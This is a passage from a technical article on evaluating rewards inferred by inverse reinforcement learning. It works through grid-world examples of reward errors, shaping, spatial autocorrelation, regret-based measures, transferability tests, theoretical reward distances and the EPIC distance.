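- A long wave rises and falls once across the ten columns. A cell's vertical neighbours have the same number as the cell itself, and its horizontal neighbours average cos 36° ≈ 0.81 times that number. So λ is about 0.905 and the multiplier is about 7.1.
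- On a checkerboard, all four neighbours have the opposite sign. So λ is −1 and the multiplier is 1/1.95 ≈ 0.51.

The formula for V is linear in R, so it also applies to the difference between two rewards. Each error in the table has a root-mean-square size of 0.1, and the table also includes an error in a single cell for comparison.

| Error in the reward | Pointwise error | Error in the random walk's value |
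|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high everywhere | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Long wave between −0.14 and 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 too high in one cell | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Checkerboard of 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.051 |

The constant error changes the values 39 times as much as the checkerboard error does. With γ = 0.99, the ratio would be 199. An evaluator who looks only at pointwise error can't distinguish between these four.

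### Why a large value error can be harmless

The constant error is harmless here, even though it is at the top of the table. Suppose the true reward is 0.15 in one goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The agent has to move at every step, so its best policy is to step in and out of the goal forever, collecting 0.15 every other step. That policy is still the best one if every cell's reward is 0.1 higher.

The checkerboard error, 0.1 on black cells and −0.1 on white ones, doesn't change it either, because every move leads to a cell of the other colour, as in the earlier chessboard example. Both errors are potential shaping, and in each case the potential is the negative of the value error. It is −2 everywhere for the constant error, and −0.051 on black cells and 0.051 on white ones for the checkerboard error.

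The long wave changes the agent's behavior when the goal is in its trough, where the error is −0.14. Under the faulty reward, stepping in and out of the goal loses about 0.05 per step on average. An agent that walks five columns to the crest and then moves up and down along it earns 0.14 at every step there. So the agent leaves the goal, and its true return starting from the goal drops from 1.54 to 0.15. The wave has about a third of the constant's value error, but it is the only one of the three patterns that lowers the agent's true return in this example.

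If the agent also has a fifth action, "stay", the constant error remains harmless but the checkerboard error becomes harmful. When the goal is on a white cell, the faulty reward is 0.05 there and 0.1 on each neighbouring black cell, so the agent steps off the goal and stays next to it forever. Its true return is 0.15, compared with 3 if it had stayed on the goal. This change is hard to detect from the random walk, because the checkerboard's multiplier only rises from 0.51 to 0.64 when all five actions are equally likely.

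Many published test grids have such an action. Bumping into a wall can have the same effect, as in the car park described earlier. Wrapping a grid with an odd number of columns can too, because two cells of the same colour then meet at the seam.

Sharp detail in the reward can matter a lot even though averaging nearly erases it. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) used only five smooth patterns to approximate a reward for reaching a goal in a four-room grid. The best policy for the approximate reward never reached the goal. The patterns they left out oscillate more and are the ones a random walk shrinks the most.

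They also prove that the largest error in the optimal value is at most the graph norm of the reward divided by (1 − γ)√μ. The graph norm measures how much a map changes between connected cells, and μ is 1 − λ for the sharpest pattern kept. The bound is informative for smooth rewards but not for isolated goals. For a reward of 1 in a single cell of the wrapped grid, the graph norm is 1 and μ can't exceed 2, so the bound is at least 14, but the optimal values never exceed 10.3.

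An agent that follows the values of a random walk can also go the wrong way. If there is a single positive reward and moves are certain, choosing the action with the highest random-walk value leads to the goal. A cell's value is at most the value of its best action, so each such move that doesn't reach the goal leads to a cell whose value is higher by a factor of at least 1/γ. Values are bounded, so the agent must eventually reach the goal. This argument fails when there are also penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that can reach its cheese only through a narrow corridor with walls of lava. A random walker usually falls into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value, and a mouse that follows these values avoids it even though the best policy is to walk straight through.

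### Distance, walls and doorways

The optimal value function doesn't have this problem, because it assumes that the agent will act well afterwards. It is also harder to calculate, since a change in the reward may change the policy and with it the matrix P. With one goal, though, the result is simple. If reaching the goal gives 1 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0, then the optimal value of a cell is

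V = γᵈ

where d is the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal. At γ = 0.9, a cell ten steps away has a value of 0.35.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching formula for another common reward, −1 per step until the agent arrives. The value at d steps from the goal is then −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), or about −6.5 at ten steps with γ = 0.9. This value map is the first one multiplied by 10 with 10 subtracted, so both lead the agent along the same paths even though they look very different.

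Opryshko and colleagues also invert the formulas to estimate distances from learned value functions. The estimates are consistent at short range but poor at long range. Their average violation of the triangle inequality was at most 3.1 steps among nearby states, but more than 570 steps over all states. This is partly because distant values are almost equal. At γ = 0.99, the values of states 500 and 600 steps away differ by only 0.004. An evaluator comparing learned value maps can therefore expect them to be unreliable far from the reward.

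The distance d is measured along the path the agent must take around walls. Suppose a goal lies beside a wall. The open cell next to the goal has a value of 0.9, but a cell just across the wall might be 21 steps away, and its value would be 0.11. Gustafson and Daw (2011), in *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a learner ignores this. Their simulated agents applied what they learned about one location to others nearby. When "nearby" meant straight-line distance, the agents learned quickly in simple rooms, but they wrongly spread value between cells on opposite sides of a wall, and in mazes with narrow halls or openings their learning broke down. Agents that used path distance learned these mazes at least as fast as agents that treated every cell separately.

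Narrow openings also make some cells far more important than others. Suppose two rooms with a total of 100 cells are joined by a single doorway, and a goal worth 1 lies in the right-hand room, ten steps past the doorway. An inferred reward is perfect except for a penalty of 0.35 in the doorway. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 at the doorway, slightly less than the penalty. An agent in the left-hand room therefore never crosses, and every start there loses the goal completely, although the root-mean-square error of the inferred reward is only 0.035. If the same penalty were in the middle of an open floor, the agent would walk round it, adding at most two steps.

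Counting how often the agent takes the right action also gives every cell the same weight, so it doesn't solve this problem. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) tested several methods on a sailing task, where the boat has to reach a point quickly and sailing straight into the wind carries a very large penalty. Two of the methods each matched the expert's action in 93.91% of states, but one had a total reward of −11.76, equal to the expert's, and the other had −416.44. They traced most of the losses to a small number of moves against the wind.

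### Competing goals

With two goals, each cell's optimal value is the higher of two hills, and there is a border where the hills meet. On one side of it the agent goes to one goal, and on the other side to the other. If a near goal is worth 1 and a far goal is worth w, the agent should choose the far one when wγᵏ > 1, where k is the number of extra steps. This gives

k < ln w / ln(1/γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a goal with three times the reward of a nearer one has the higher discounted value if it is less than about 10.4 steps farther away. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 109 steps.

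Whether a reward error does harm can depend on the discount factor. Suppose the inferred reward for the far goal is 2 and the true reward is 3. At γ = 0.9, the error lowers the limit on how many extra steps an agent will take to reach the far goal from 10.4 to 6.6, so agents that start between these limits go to the wrong goal. An agent loses 30% of its achievable return if the better goal is seven steps farther away, 14% if it is nine steps farther, and nothing right at the true limit. At γ = 0.99, the limit drops from 109 to 69. No two cells on a ten-by-ten grid without walls or wrapping are more than 18 steps apart, so the error doesn't change which goal any agent chooses.

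But a high discount factor also makes some small errors more serious. On that grid at γ = 0.99, a goal worth 20% more than the other is the better choice from every cell. An error that swaps the order of two nearly equal goals would then send every agent to the wrong one, although the loss would be modest because their values are so close.

### Measuring how clustered a map is

The wave and the checkerboard differ in how similar neighbouring cells are, a property that geographers call spatial autocorrelation. The best-known measure of it is Moran's I, which began as a way of analysing agricultural data on two-dimensional grids, according to *Fast Spatial Autocorrelation* (2020). For N cells with values z and mean z̄, the formula is

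I = (N/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − z̄)(zⱼ − z̄) / Σᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. The result is usually between −1 and 1. It is positive when neighbours tend to be alike, close to 0 when the arrangement looks random, and negative when neighbours tend to differ.

In a four-by-four grid with a reward of 1 in each cell of the left half and −1 in each cell of the right half, the mean reward is 0, and 24 pairs of cells share a side. The rewards match in 20 of these pairs and differ in the 4 that straddle the middle, so Moran's I is (20 − 4)/24, or about 0.67. On a checkerboard of the same rewards, all 24 pairs differ, and Moran's I is −1.

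These scores depend on which cells count as neighbours. If cells that touch at a corner count too, the two halves score 0.52 and the checkerboard only −0.14. The textbook chapter *Spatial Autocorrelation* also recommends dividing each cell's weights by its number of neighbours, so that cells in the middle don't count for more than cells at the edge. This raises the score of the two halves from 0.67 to 0.71. The chapter tests whether a score could be due to chance by shuffling the values among the locations many times and recalculating I each time. For average incomes in the counties of Maine, I was 0.28, and only 3 of 199 shuffles gave a more extreme result.

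Moran's I is directly related to smoothing. On the wrapped grid, with the four adjacent cells as neighbours, the I of a repeating pattern is exactly its λ. I is 0.90 for the long wave and −1 for the checkerboard, and the multiplier for each is 1/(1 − γI). Clustered errors are therefore likely to add up in the random walk's values, while scattered errors are likely to partly cancel. However, Moran's I is undefined for the constant error, which has the largest multiplier, because the formula gives 0/0.

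Moran's I describes a single map of rewards or errors. It is not an established distance between reward functions, and it would be a poor one because a reward function and its negative have the same I. The I of a reward map also doesn't predict the I of its value map. A single goal in the corner of the four-by-four grid gives a reward map with an I of −0.02, as if the rewards were scattered at random, but the optimal values at γ = 0.9 have an I of 0.66.

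Outside reinforcement learning, researchers apply Moran's I to errors. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calculates it on the errors of a prediction model for Chicago and penalises the model during training when those errors cluster. Nowosad and Meyer (2025), in *Investigating Moran's I Properties for Spatial Machine Learning*, use 300 simulated maps to study it as a way to evaluate models. A similar check on an inferred reward could show an evaluator where to look for problems, but the evaluator would still need another measure to find out whether the errors matter.

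### Random and structured test grids

Experimenters choose the true reward in a benchmark, and their choices vary widely. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) uses 8 by 8 grids. In one version, each cell has a random reward between −2 and 2. In the other, three randomly chosen cells have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) uses a 32 by 32 grid, with positive reward in two opposite corner regions and negative reward everywhere else. The agent can stay still, and its moves go in a random direction 30% of the time.

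Ratia and colleagues argue against using random rewards. In their preliminary tests, grids with such rewards had so little structure that an algorithm only had to find the goal to do well, which made it hard to draw conclusions about the algorithms. They designed two grids instead. In one, the agent has to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a slightly better corner. In the other, it has to stay on certain paths to reach a goal. Both have cells, like the doorway above, where a single wrong move loses a lot of reward.

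The choice also matters because of smoothing. If the errors in an inferred reward are independent from cell to cell, the random walk on the wrapped grid multiplies their typical size by about 2.9. If a method gets a whole region wrong, as it easily could on a map made of regions, the multiplier is closer to that of the long wave or the constant. Two methods with the same pointwise error could therefore look equally good on one kind of grid and very different on the other.

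Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested methods on both structured and random grids. The learner chooses where the expert gives the next demonstration. An earlier method always picks the cells where its predictions of the expert's action are least certain. The structured grid has a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave and where all actions are equally good, so the expert picks at random. The earlier method chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. On a random eight-by-eight grid, the same method made progress for about 50 queries before it got stuck, so testing on that grid alone would not have shown that the method can fail from the start.

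The starting cells also made a difference. When the agent could start anywhere on the eight-by-eight grid, a method designed to learn the reward and one designed to learn good behaviour did about equally well at both tasks. On a ten-by-ten random grid with only two possible starts, the behaviour-focused method reached zero regret within 50 queries, and the reward-focused one fell behind. Most cells in that grid hardly matter to an agent with two possible starts, so learning their rewards precisely is wasted effort, even though it would lower the average pointwise error over all 100 cells.

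A single score on a single grid is therefore hard to interpret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the inferred and true rewards on a 16-by-16 grid with a "stay" action. (Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without subtracting the means first.) The best policies for the two rewards agree in 94% of cells. They differ in the other 15 or so, and how much that matters depends on whether those cells are in a doorway or an empty corner. The paper compares 0.85 with a score of around 0 for a random reward, but that baseline holds only if the rewards are centred on zero. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

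### Inferring rewards with a shorter horizon

The discount factor controls how much distant rewards add to a state's value. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away is discounted to 82% of its size, and at γ = 0.9 to 12%. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner inferring the reward often does better with a lower discount factor than the expert's.

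Their explanation is overfitting. When γ is high, distant rewards can influence every choice, so more policies can be optimal under some reward, and a few demonstrations don't rule many of them out. A lower γ leaves fewer candidates, but it also makes the agent more short-sighted than the expert. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the value lost that has one term for each effect. With N demonstrated state-action pairs, a true discount factor γ₀ and rewards between 0 and R_max, the bound is

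2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(|S||Π_γ|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term on the left grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The term on the right is zero when γ equals γ₀.

The bound explains the trade-off but is far too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand term alone is 90 times R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. The case for shorter horizons therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

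Xu and colleagues ran two standard methods on four kinds of task, all with a true discount factor γ of 0.99. Two of the tasks had a few random goals, four on a 10-by-10 grid and six on a 15-by-15 grid. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, so more of the cells had rewards. They measured error by counting the cells where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best γ was below 0.99 for both methods, in all four tasks and with every amount of data. It was high when demonstrations were very scarce, fell as their number grew, and then rose again. Holding back a fifth of the demonstrations and choosing the γ that best predicted them worked almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

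Their count of wrong actions treats a mistake in a doorway the same as one in a corner, a weakness that Ratia and colleagues pointed out. The count shows that the learned policies were closer to the expert's, but not how much the remaining mistakes reduce return.

A reward inferred in this way can also have a large pointwise error because it compensates for a difference in discount factor. Suppose the expert has γ = 0.99 and walks 18 extra steps to a goal that is worth three times as much as a nearer one. With γ = 0.9, this choice is optimal only if the far goal is worth at least 6.7 times as much, so a learner that uses γ = 0.9 will infer a ratio of at least 6.7 instead of the true 3. An agent that plans with this inferred reward and γ = 0.9 will make the same choice as the expert. If an evaluator corrected the ratio to 3 but left the agent's γ at 0.9, the agent would go to the nearer goal.

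## Comparing rewards by the behaviour and value they produce

An evaluator can let an agent optimise the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns, rather than compare the two reward functions number by number. A mistake in a doorway the agent often passes through then lowers the score much more than a mistake in a corner it rarely visits. Potential shaping and positive scaling of the inferred reward do not affect the score, because neither changes the best policy.

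### Four measures

Write π* for the best policy under the true reward, π̂ for the best policy under the inferred reward, and V^π(s) for the true value of a policy π from state s. The expected value difference is the average loss over the starting states:

EVD = E[V^π\*(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀)]

This is regret under another name. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common metric in the field. Arora and Doshi recommend a close relative, the inverse learning error, which takes a norm of the loss over all states:

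ILE = ‖V^π\* − V^π̂‖

Policy disagreement is the share of states in which π̂ and π* choose different actions. With J for the expected true return, the normalised regret from earlier is:

normalised regret = (J(π*) − J(π̂)) / (J(π*) − J(worst policy))

Here are the four measures for three inferred rewards in the two-cell world. For the inverse learning error, the norm is the largest loss in any state.

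| Inferred reward | Resulting policy | EVD | ILE | Disagreement | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | Go to B and remain there | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Staying reward | Always stay | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Near miss | Go to A and remain there | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1 |

All four give the shaped copy a perfect score and the near miss the worst possible one, but each has a blind spot.

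The expected value difference (EVD) does not account for states that the agent never reaches from its usual starting states. If the agent always starts in B, the staying reward has an EVD of 0, even though an agent that started in A would stay there forever. The EVD is also in the units of the true reward, so a difference of 5 may be severe in one task and negligible in another.

The inverse learning error covers every state, including states that may never matter. Its meaning also depends on the norm used to combine the losses across states. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) adds up the losses over all states, which equals the number of states times the average loss from a uniformly random starting state. On a grid of 100 cells, a total of 10 could mean a loss of 0.1 in every cell, or a loss of 10 in one cell and none in the rest.

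Policy disagreement doesn't measure how much value a wrong action loses, as in the sailing task described earlier. It can also count differences between equally good actions. On an open ten-by-ten grid with one goal, each of the 81 cells outside the goal's row and column has two equally good moves, so two optimal policies can disagree in 81% of the cells.

Normalised regret removes the units but depends on how bad the worst policy is. Suppose the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −1,000. An agent that earns nothing has a normalised regret of about 0.01. If every policy earns the same, the formula gives 0/0.

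### Training an agent as a test

An evaluator can calculate π̂ exactly in a small grid world. In larger tasks, they have to train an agent on the inferred reward and watch what it does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. Its great advantage is that it measures what a user would lose by relying on the inferred reward. For example, if a robot walks well, a user who wanted it to walk has no reason to care about the reward function.

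The method requires a lot of computation. Gleave and colleagues used it on six reward functions for a simulated agent that must get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained nine agents for each reward function in each of two mazes, or 108 training runs in total.

The result also depends on how well the training works, so a good reward can fail the test because the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. The equivalent but unhelpful reward from earlier, with a potential of −400 in B, could easily fail this way. The maze results show a mild case of this problem. In the second maze, agents trained on the true reward had an average true return of −6.59, while agents trained on a reward inferred from preferences got −5.04. No inferred reward can beat the true one if training works perfectly, so training error or luck must explain the difference.

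Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward and a policy together, and the policy can do well even when the reward is poor for training new agents. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of the method in the first maze. The policies trained alongside the rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as agents trained on the true reward (−5.19). New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards, in the same maze, had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. A researcher who reported only the original policies' returns would have concluded that these rewards were good. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made, but not for the different moves of a new learner.

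### Changing the environment

An inferred reward can score perfectly in one environment and still be seriously wrong. In the example of the three destinations, suppose A, B and C are truly worth 10, 8 and 0, and the inferred reward gives them 10, 0 and 8. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and all four measures are 0. If A closes, the agent goes to C and earns 0 instead of the 8 available at B, so its normalised regret rises from 0 to 1.

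The same can happen when every place stays reachable but moves become less reliable. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a three-by-three grid, "Path" and "Cliff", which have the same best policy if every move works. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff is to detour along the top row, taking a penalty of −1 there to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff with a penalty of −4. Watching agents in the version without slips would not reveal this difference.

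The natural remedy is to retrain the agent in an altered environment. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their second maze, so that a policy copied from the first maze runs straight into it. The reward inferred from preferences passed this test, as did one fitted directly to reward labels (−6.30). The two adversarial rewards failed again, scoring −22.7 and −29.0.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses this kind of test to define transferability. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if an agent that optimises it loses at most ε of true value in each. The agent may find a new policy for each environment but must use the same reward in all of them.

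In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the worst loss over a set of environments as their main score. In one experiment, they generated random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. The learners saw 100 expert trajectories from one or more of ten training environments, which differed only in their starting states and transitions. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. They ran one version with training environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree and another with uneven differences.

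| Method | Worst loss × 100, even differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy the expert's actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Infer a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. Inferring a reward transferred better than copying only when the learner saw the expert in several environments, although better transfer is a common argument for inferring rewards.

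The most informative environment can be one where the expert cannot reach the goal. In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. When the learner chose its mazes, it did as well with 20 trajectories as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

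Any such procedure can offer only limited guarantees. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in a new environment. Part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from features of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training ones, so more demonstrations from the training environments don't reduce it.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar negative result for the discount factor. If a method can't distinguish a reward from its shaped copies, it can't guarantee good behaviour when γ changes, even slightly. The best policy for the shaped copy, which was built for γ = 0.5, stays the same until γ reaches 0.75. If the potential in B were 400 instead of 4, the best policy would change at γ = 0.5025.

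### Ties between optimal policies

The measures above assume that the inferred reward has a single best policy. If it has several, the score depends on which one the agent follows. An inferred reward that is zero everywhere, for example, can give a normalised regret anywhere from 0 to 1.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by defining the loss as the largest that any optimal policy for the inferred reward could cause, in any state and at any time step. In the two-cell world, this gives the zero reward a loss of 2, the same as the near miss.

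Another approach, entropy regularisation, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the best policy unique. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), which infers rewards in large populations of interacting agents, uses this property to compare policies by their difference in true expected return and by a version of policy disagreement for randomised policies. The second measure sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) over all states and times. Villin and colleagues also use entropy regularisation.

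The drawback is that the scale of the reward now affects the result. With a bonus of weight 1, an agent in the two-cell world that optimises the true reward goes to B on about 73% of its steps and has a true return of 1.46. If every entry of the true reward is ten times smaller, the bonus dominates, and the agent goes to B on only 52.5% of its steps, with a return of 1.05. The near miss gives 0.95, so a harmless change of units looks almost as bad as a reversed reward. An evaluator who uses this approach should rescale the rewards first, or optimise them without the bonus.

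### A goal one cell away

The inverse learning error compares two policies under the *true* reward. A comparison with a similar name but a very different meaning takes the difference between the optimal value maps of the inferred and true rewards. Each map is calculated under its own reward, so the difference doesn't measure how much true reward the policy derived from the inferred reward would obtain.

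In an open ten-by-ten grid, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. The true reward is 1 for every step that starts in the goal cell and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent at the goal stays there and collects a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and an agent d steps away can expect 20 × 0.95ᵈ. The inferred reward is identical except that its goal is one cell to the right of the true one.

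| Starting cell | Optimal value, true reward | Optimal value, inferred reward | True value of the inferred reward's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Inferred goal | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Four cells left of the true goal | 16.3 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Four cells right of the true goal | 16.3 | 17.1 | 0 |

The displaced goal is one step closer to every cell or one step farther away, so the two value maps differ by about 5% everywhere, and by at most 1. But the agent walks to the wrong cell and stays there. From any start, it collects at most one reward, when passing through the true goal, so it loses at least 95% of what it could have collected, with a largest loss of 19.

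A higher discount factor makes the value maps more alike but increases the agent's loss from the mistake. At γ = 0.99, the maps differ by about 1% and the agent loses at least 99%.

Value spreads smoothly over the grid, so moving the goal by one cell barely changes the value map. However, the agent's decision to stop depends on which cell has the highest value. Comparing the two rewards cell by cell would reveal the mismatch much more clearly in this case, because their correlation is about −0.01.

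The size of the loss also depends on whether the agent has a "stay" action. Without one, it has to step in and out of the inferred goal forever. The true goal is one of the neighbouring cells, which are all equally good under the inferred reward, so the agent loses nothing if it always steps out onto the true goal and almost everything if it always picks another neighbour.

Comparing optimal value maps can also overstate the difference between two rewards. The shaped copy's map is far from the true reward's map, although an agent that optimises the shaped copy loses no true reward.

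### Distances used in theory

Theorists want to prove that a learning method gets close to the truth given enough data, so they need a distance for "close". Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the policy fixed and compare its value under the two rewards. For a policy π and rewards r and r̂, their distance is

d^π(r, r̂) = sup over h of E[ |V_h^π(s_h; r) − V_h^π(s_h; r̂)| ]

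where h is the time step and s_h is the state that π has reached by then. Averaging over visited states means that places the policy never goes don't count. A stronger version, d^all, takes the policy for which the distance is largest.

An inferred reward can have a small d^π for the best policy and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose the inferred reward in the two-cell world matches the true one except that it gives 5 for staying in A. The best policy under the true reward never stays in A, so its d^π is 0. But an agent that optimises the inferred reward goes to A and stays there.

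Zhao and colleagues therefore add a condition called monotonicity, which says that the inferred reward must never be higher than the true one. With this condition, a distance of ε guarantees a regret of at most ε:

- Under the inferred reward, the best true policy is worth at most ε less than its true value.
- The agent's chosen policy is worth at least as much as that under the inferred reward.
- The true reward is never lower than the inferred one, so the chosen policy's true value is at least as high again.

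If staying in A gave −5 instead of 5, the condition would hold and the agent would behave perfectly. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm meets the condition by lowering its reward estimates wherever data are scarce. d^all gives a guarantee without the condition. If no policy's value changes by more than ε, the regret can't exceed 2ε.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, avoid choosing a single reward and instead study the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. The earlier inequality with the function ψ describes these rewards, except that actions the expert never takes may now be as good as the expert's own.

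To compare the true feasible set with an estimated one, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use the Hausdorff distance. For every reward in each set, find the closest reward in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these closest distances:

H = max{ sup over r of inf over r̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ of inf over r of d(r, r̂) }

Here d can be any distance between two rewards. Their main results use the largest pointwise difference. They prove that if this distance is guaranteed to be at most ε, the value lost is guaranteed to be at most ε times a factor proportional to the length of the task. The factor is needed because the displaced goal has a largest pointwise error of only 1 but a loss of 19. In that example, 1/(1 − γ) = 20 serves as the task's length.

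The Hausdorff distance can also be large when the immediate consequences are tiny. In a simplified version of an example by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, an expert can flip a fair coin between states X and Y, or take an action that leads to X 51% of the time and to Y 49% of the time. The expert prefers the action, so if rewards depend only on the state, X must be worth at least as much as Y. A learner who estimates the probabilities as 49% and 51% instead will conclude that Y is worth at least as much as X. If the true rewards are 1 for X and −1 for Y, the closest pair in the learner's set is 0 and 0, so the distance is at least 1. Yet an agent that prefers Y loses only 0.02 in expected reward in this environment. It would lose 2 in an environment where it could go straight to either state, so the large distance is still a useful warning about transfer.

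In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset and can't collect more data, so parts of the environment may be missing from it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore require the expert to be optimal only from the actual starting states. If the agent always starts in B, their set of feasible rewards includes some under which it would be best to stay in A. Since the data don't show how the unseen parts work, they estimate two sets. The smaller contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition function consistent with the data, and the larger contains those feasible under at least one.

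They also divide pointwise differences by the larger of the two rewards' maximum absolute values. The result then stays the same if both rewards are rescaled by the same factor, but not if only one is rescaled. The table below applies their unweighted version to a single time step.

| Measure | True reward doubled | Shaped copy | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised regret | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest gap between optimal values | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |
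| Value gap for the worst policy (d^all) | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Pointwise difference divided by the larger maximum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |

Only normalised regret is unaffected by both scaling and shaping. The other three measures rate the near miss as closer to the true reward than the shaped copy. Comparing whole feasible sets reduces this problem, because each set already contains shaped and rescaled versions of its members (within any limit on reward size). But the distance then rates a set rather than a single reward that somebody could use. Even the exact feasible set includes the zero reward, from which an agent can learn nothing. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli leave open how their guarantee relates to a single reward chosen from the set.

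*Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the framework "a mere theoretical tool", since no algorithm can output infinitely many rewards. It also objects that all rewards outside the feasible set count as equally wrong, and proposes a graded score instead.

### Bounding the loss when the true reward is unknown

When the true reward is unknown, Brown and Niekum estimate an upper limit on a policy's regret from demonstrations alone. They use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to sample many rewards that could plausibly explain the demonstrations. For each sampled reward, they calculate what the policy's regret would be if that reward were the true one. They then report a high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, with a margin for the limited number of samples. In finance, this percentile is called the value at risk.

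Multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the method has to fix the reward's scale. Brown and Niekum write each reward as a weighted sum of features and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

They tested the method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight types of terrain and γ = 0.9. With one demonstration, the average gap between their bound and the actual loss was 0.94. With nine demonstrations it was 0.13, and the bound was at least as high as the actual loss in about 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire had a gap of 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine. No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so the older bound was useless in both cases. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new method's result with one.

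The method can also rank policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave it one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They then computed the bound for three policies. It was 0.85 for a careful driver who preferred the right-hand lane, 1.09 for one who ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one who tried to hit them. A simpler bound, which assumes the worst possible reward and compares how often each feature occurs, ranked the careful driver as the most dangerous of the three, because that driver's choice of lanes differed from the demonstrator's and lane features occur far more often than collisions.

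The bound's reliability depends on the assumptions behind the sampled rewards. In one test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. When Brown and Niekum set the reliability parameter (β in the earlier formula) to 50, which treats nearly every action as deliberate, the bound often came out lower than the actual loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but Brown and Niekum could check this because they knew the true reward. The method also has to solve the decision problem again for every reward it samples, which limits it to tasks that a computer can solve quickly.

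## The EPIC distance

Measuring regret requires finding a policy for every reward under test. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that compares reward functions directly. They believed it was the first quantitative way to evaluate rewards without training a policy. An evaluator first canonicalises each reward, converting it to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. The evaluator then compares the two standard forms using their Pearson distance, which does not depend on scale.

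### Removing the shaping

To canonicalise a reward, the evaluator chooses one distribution over states and another over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s if the agent took a random action and landed in a random state, both drawn from these distributions. Let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

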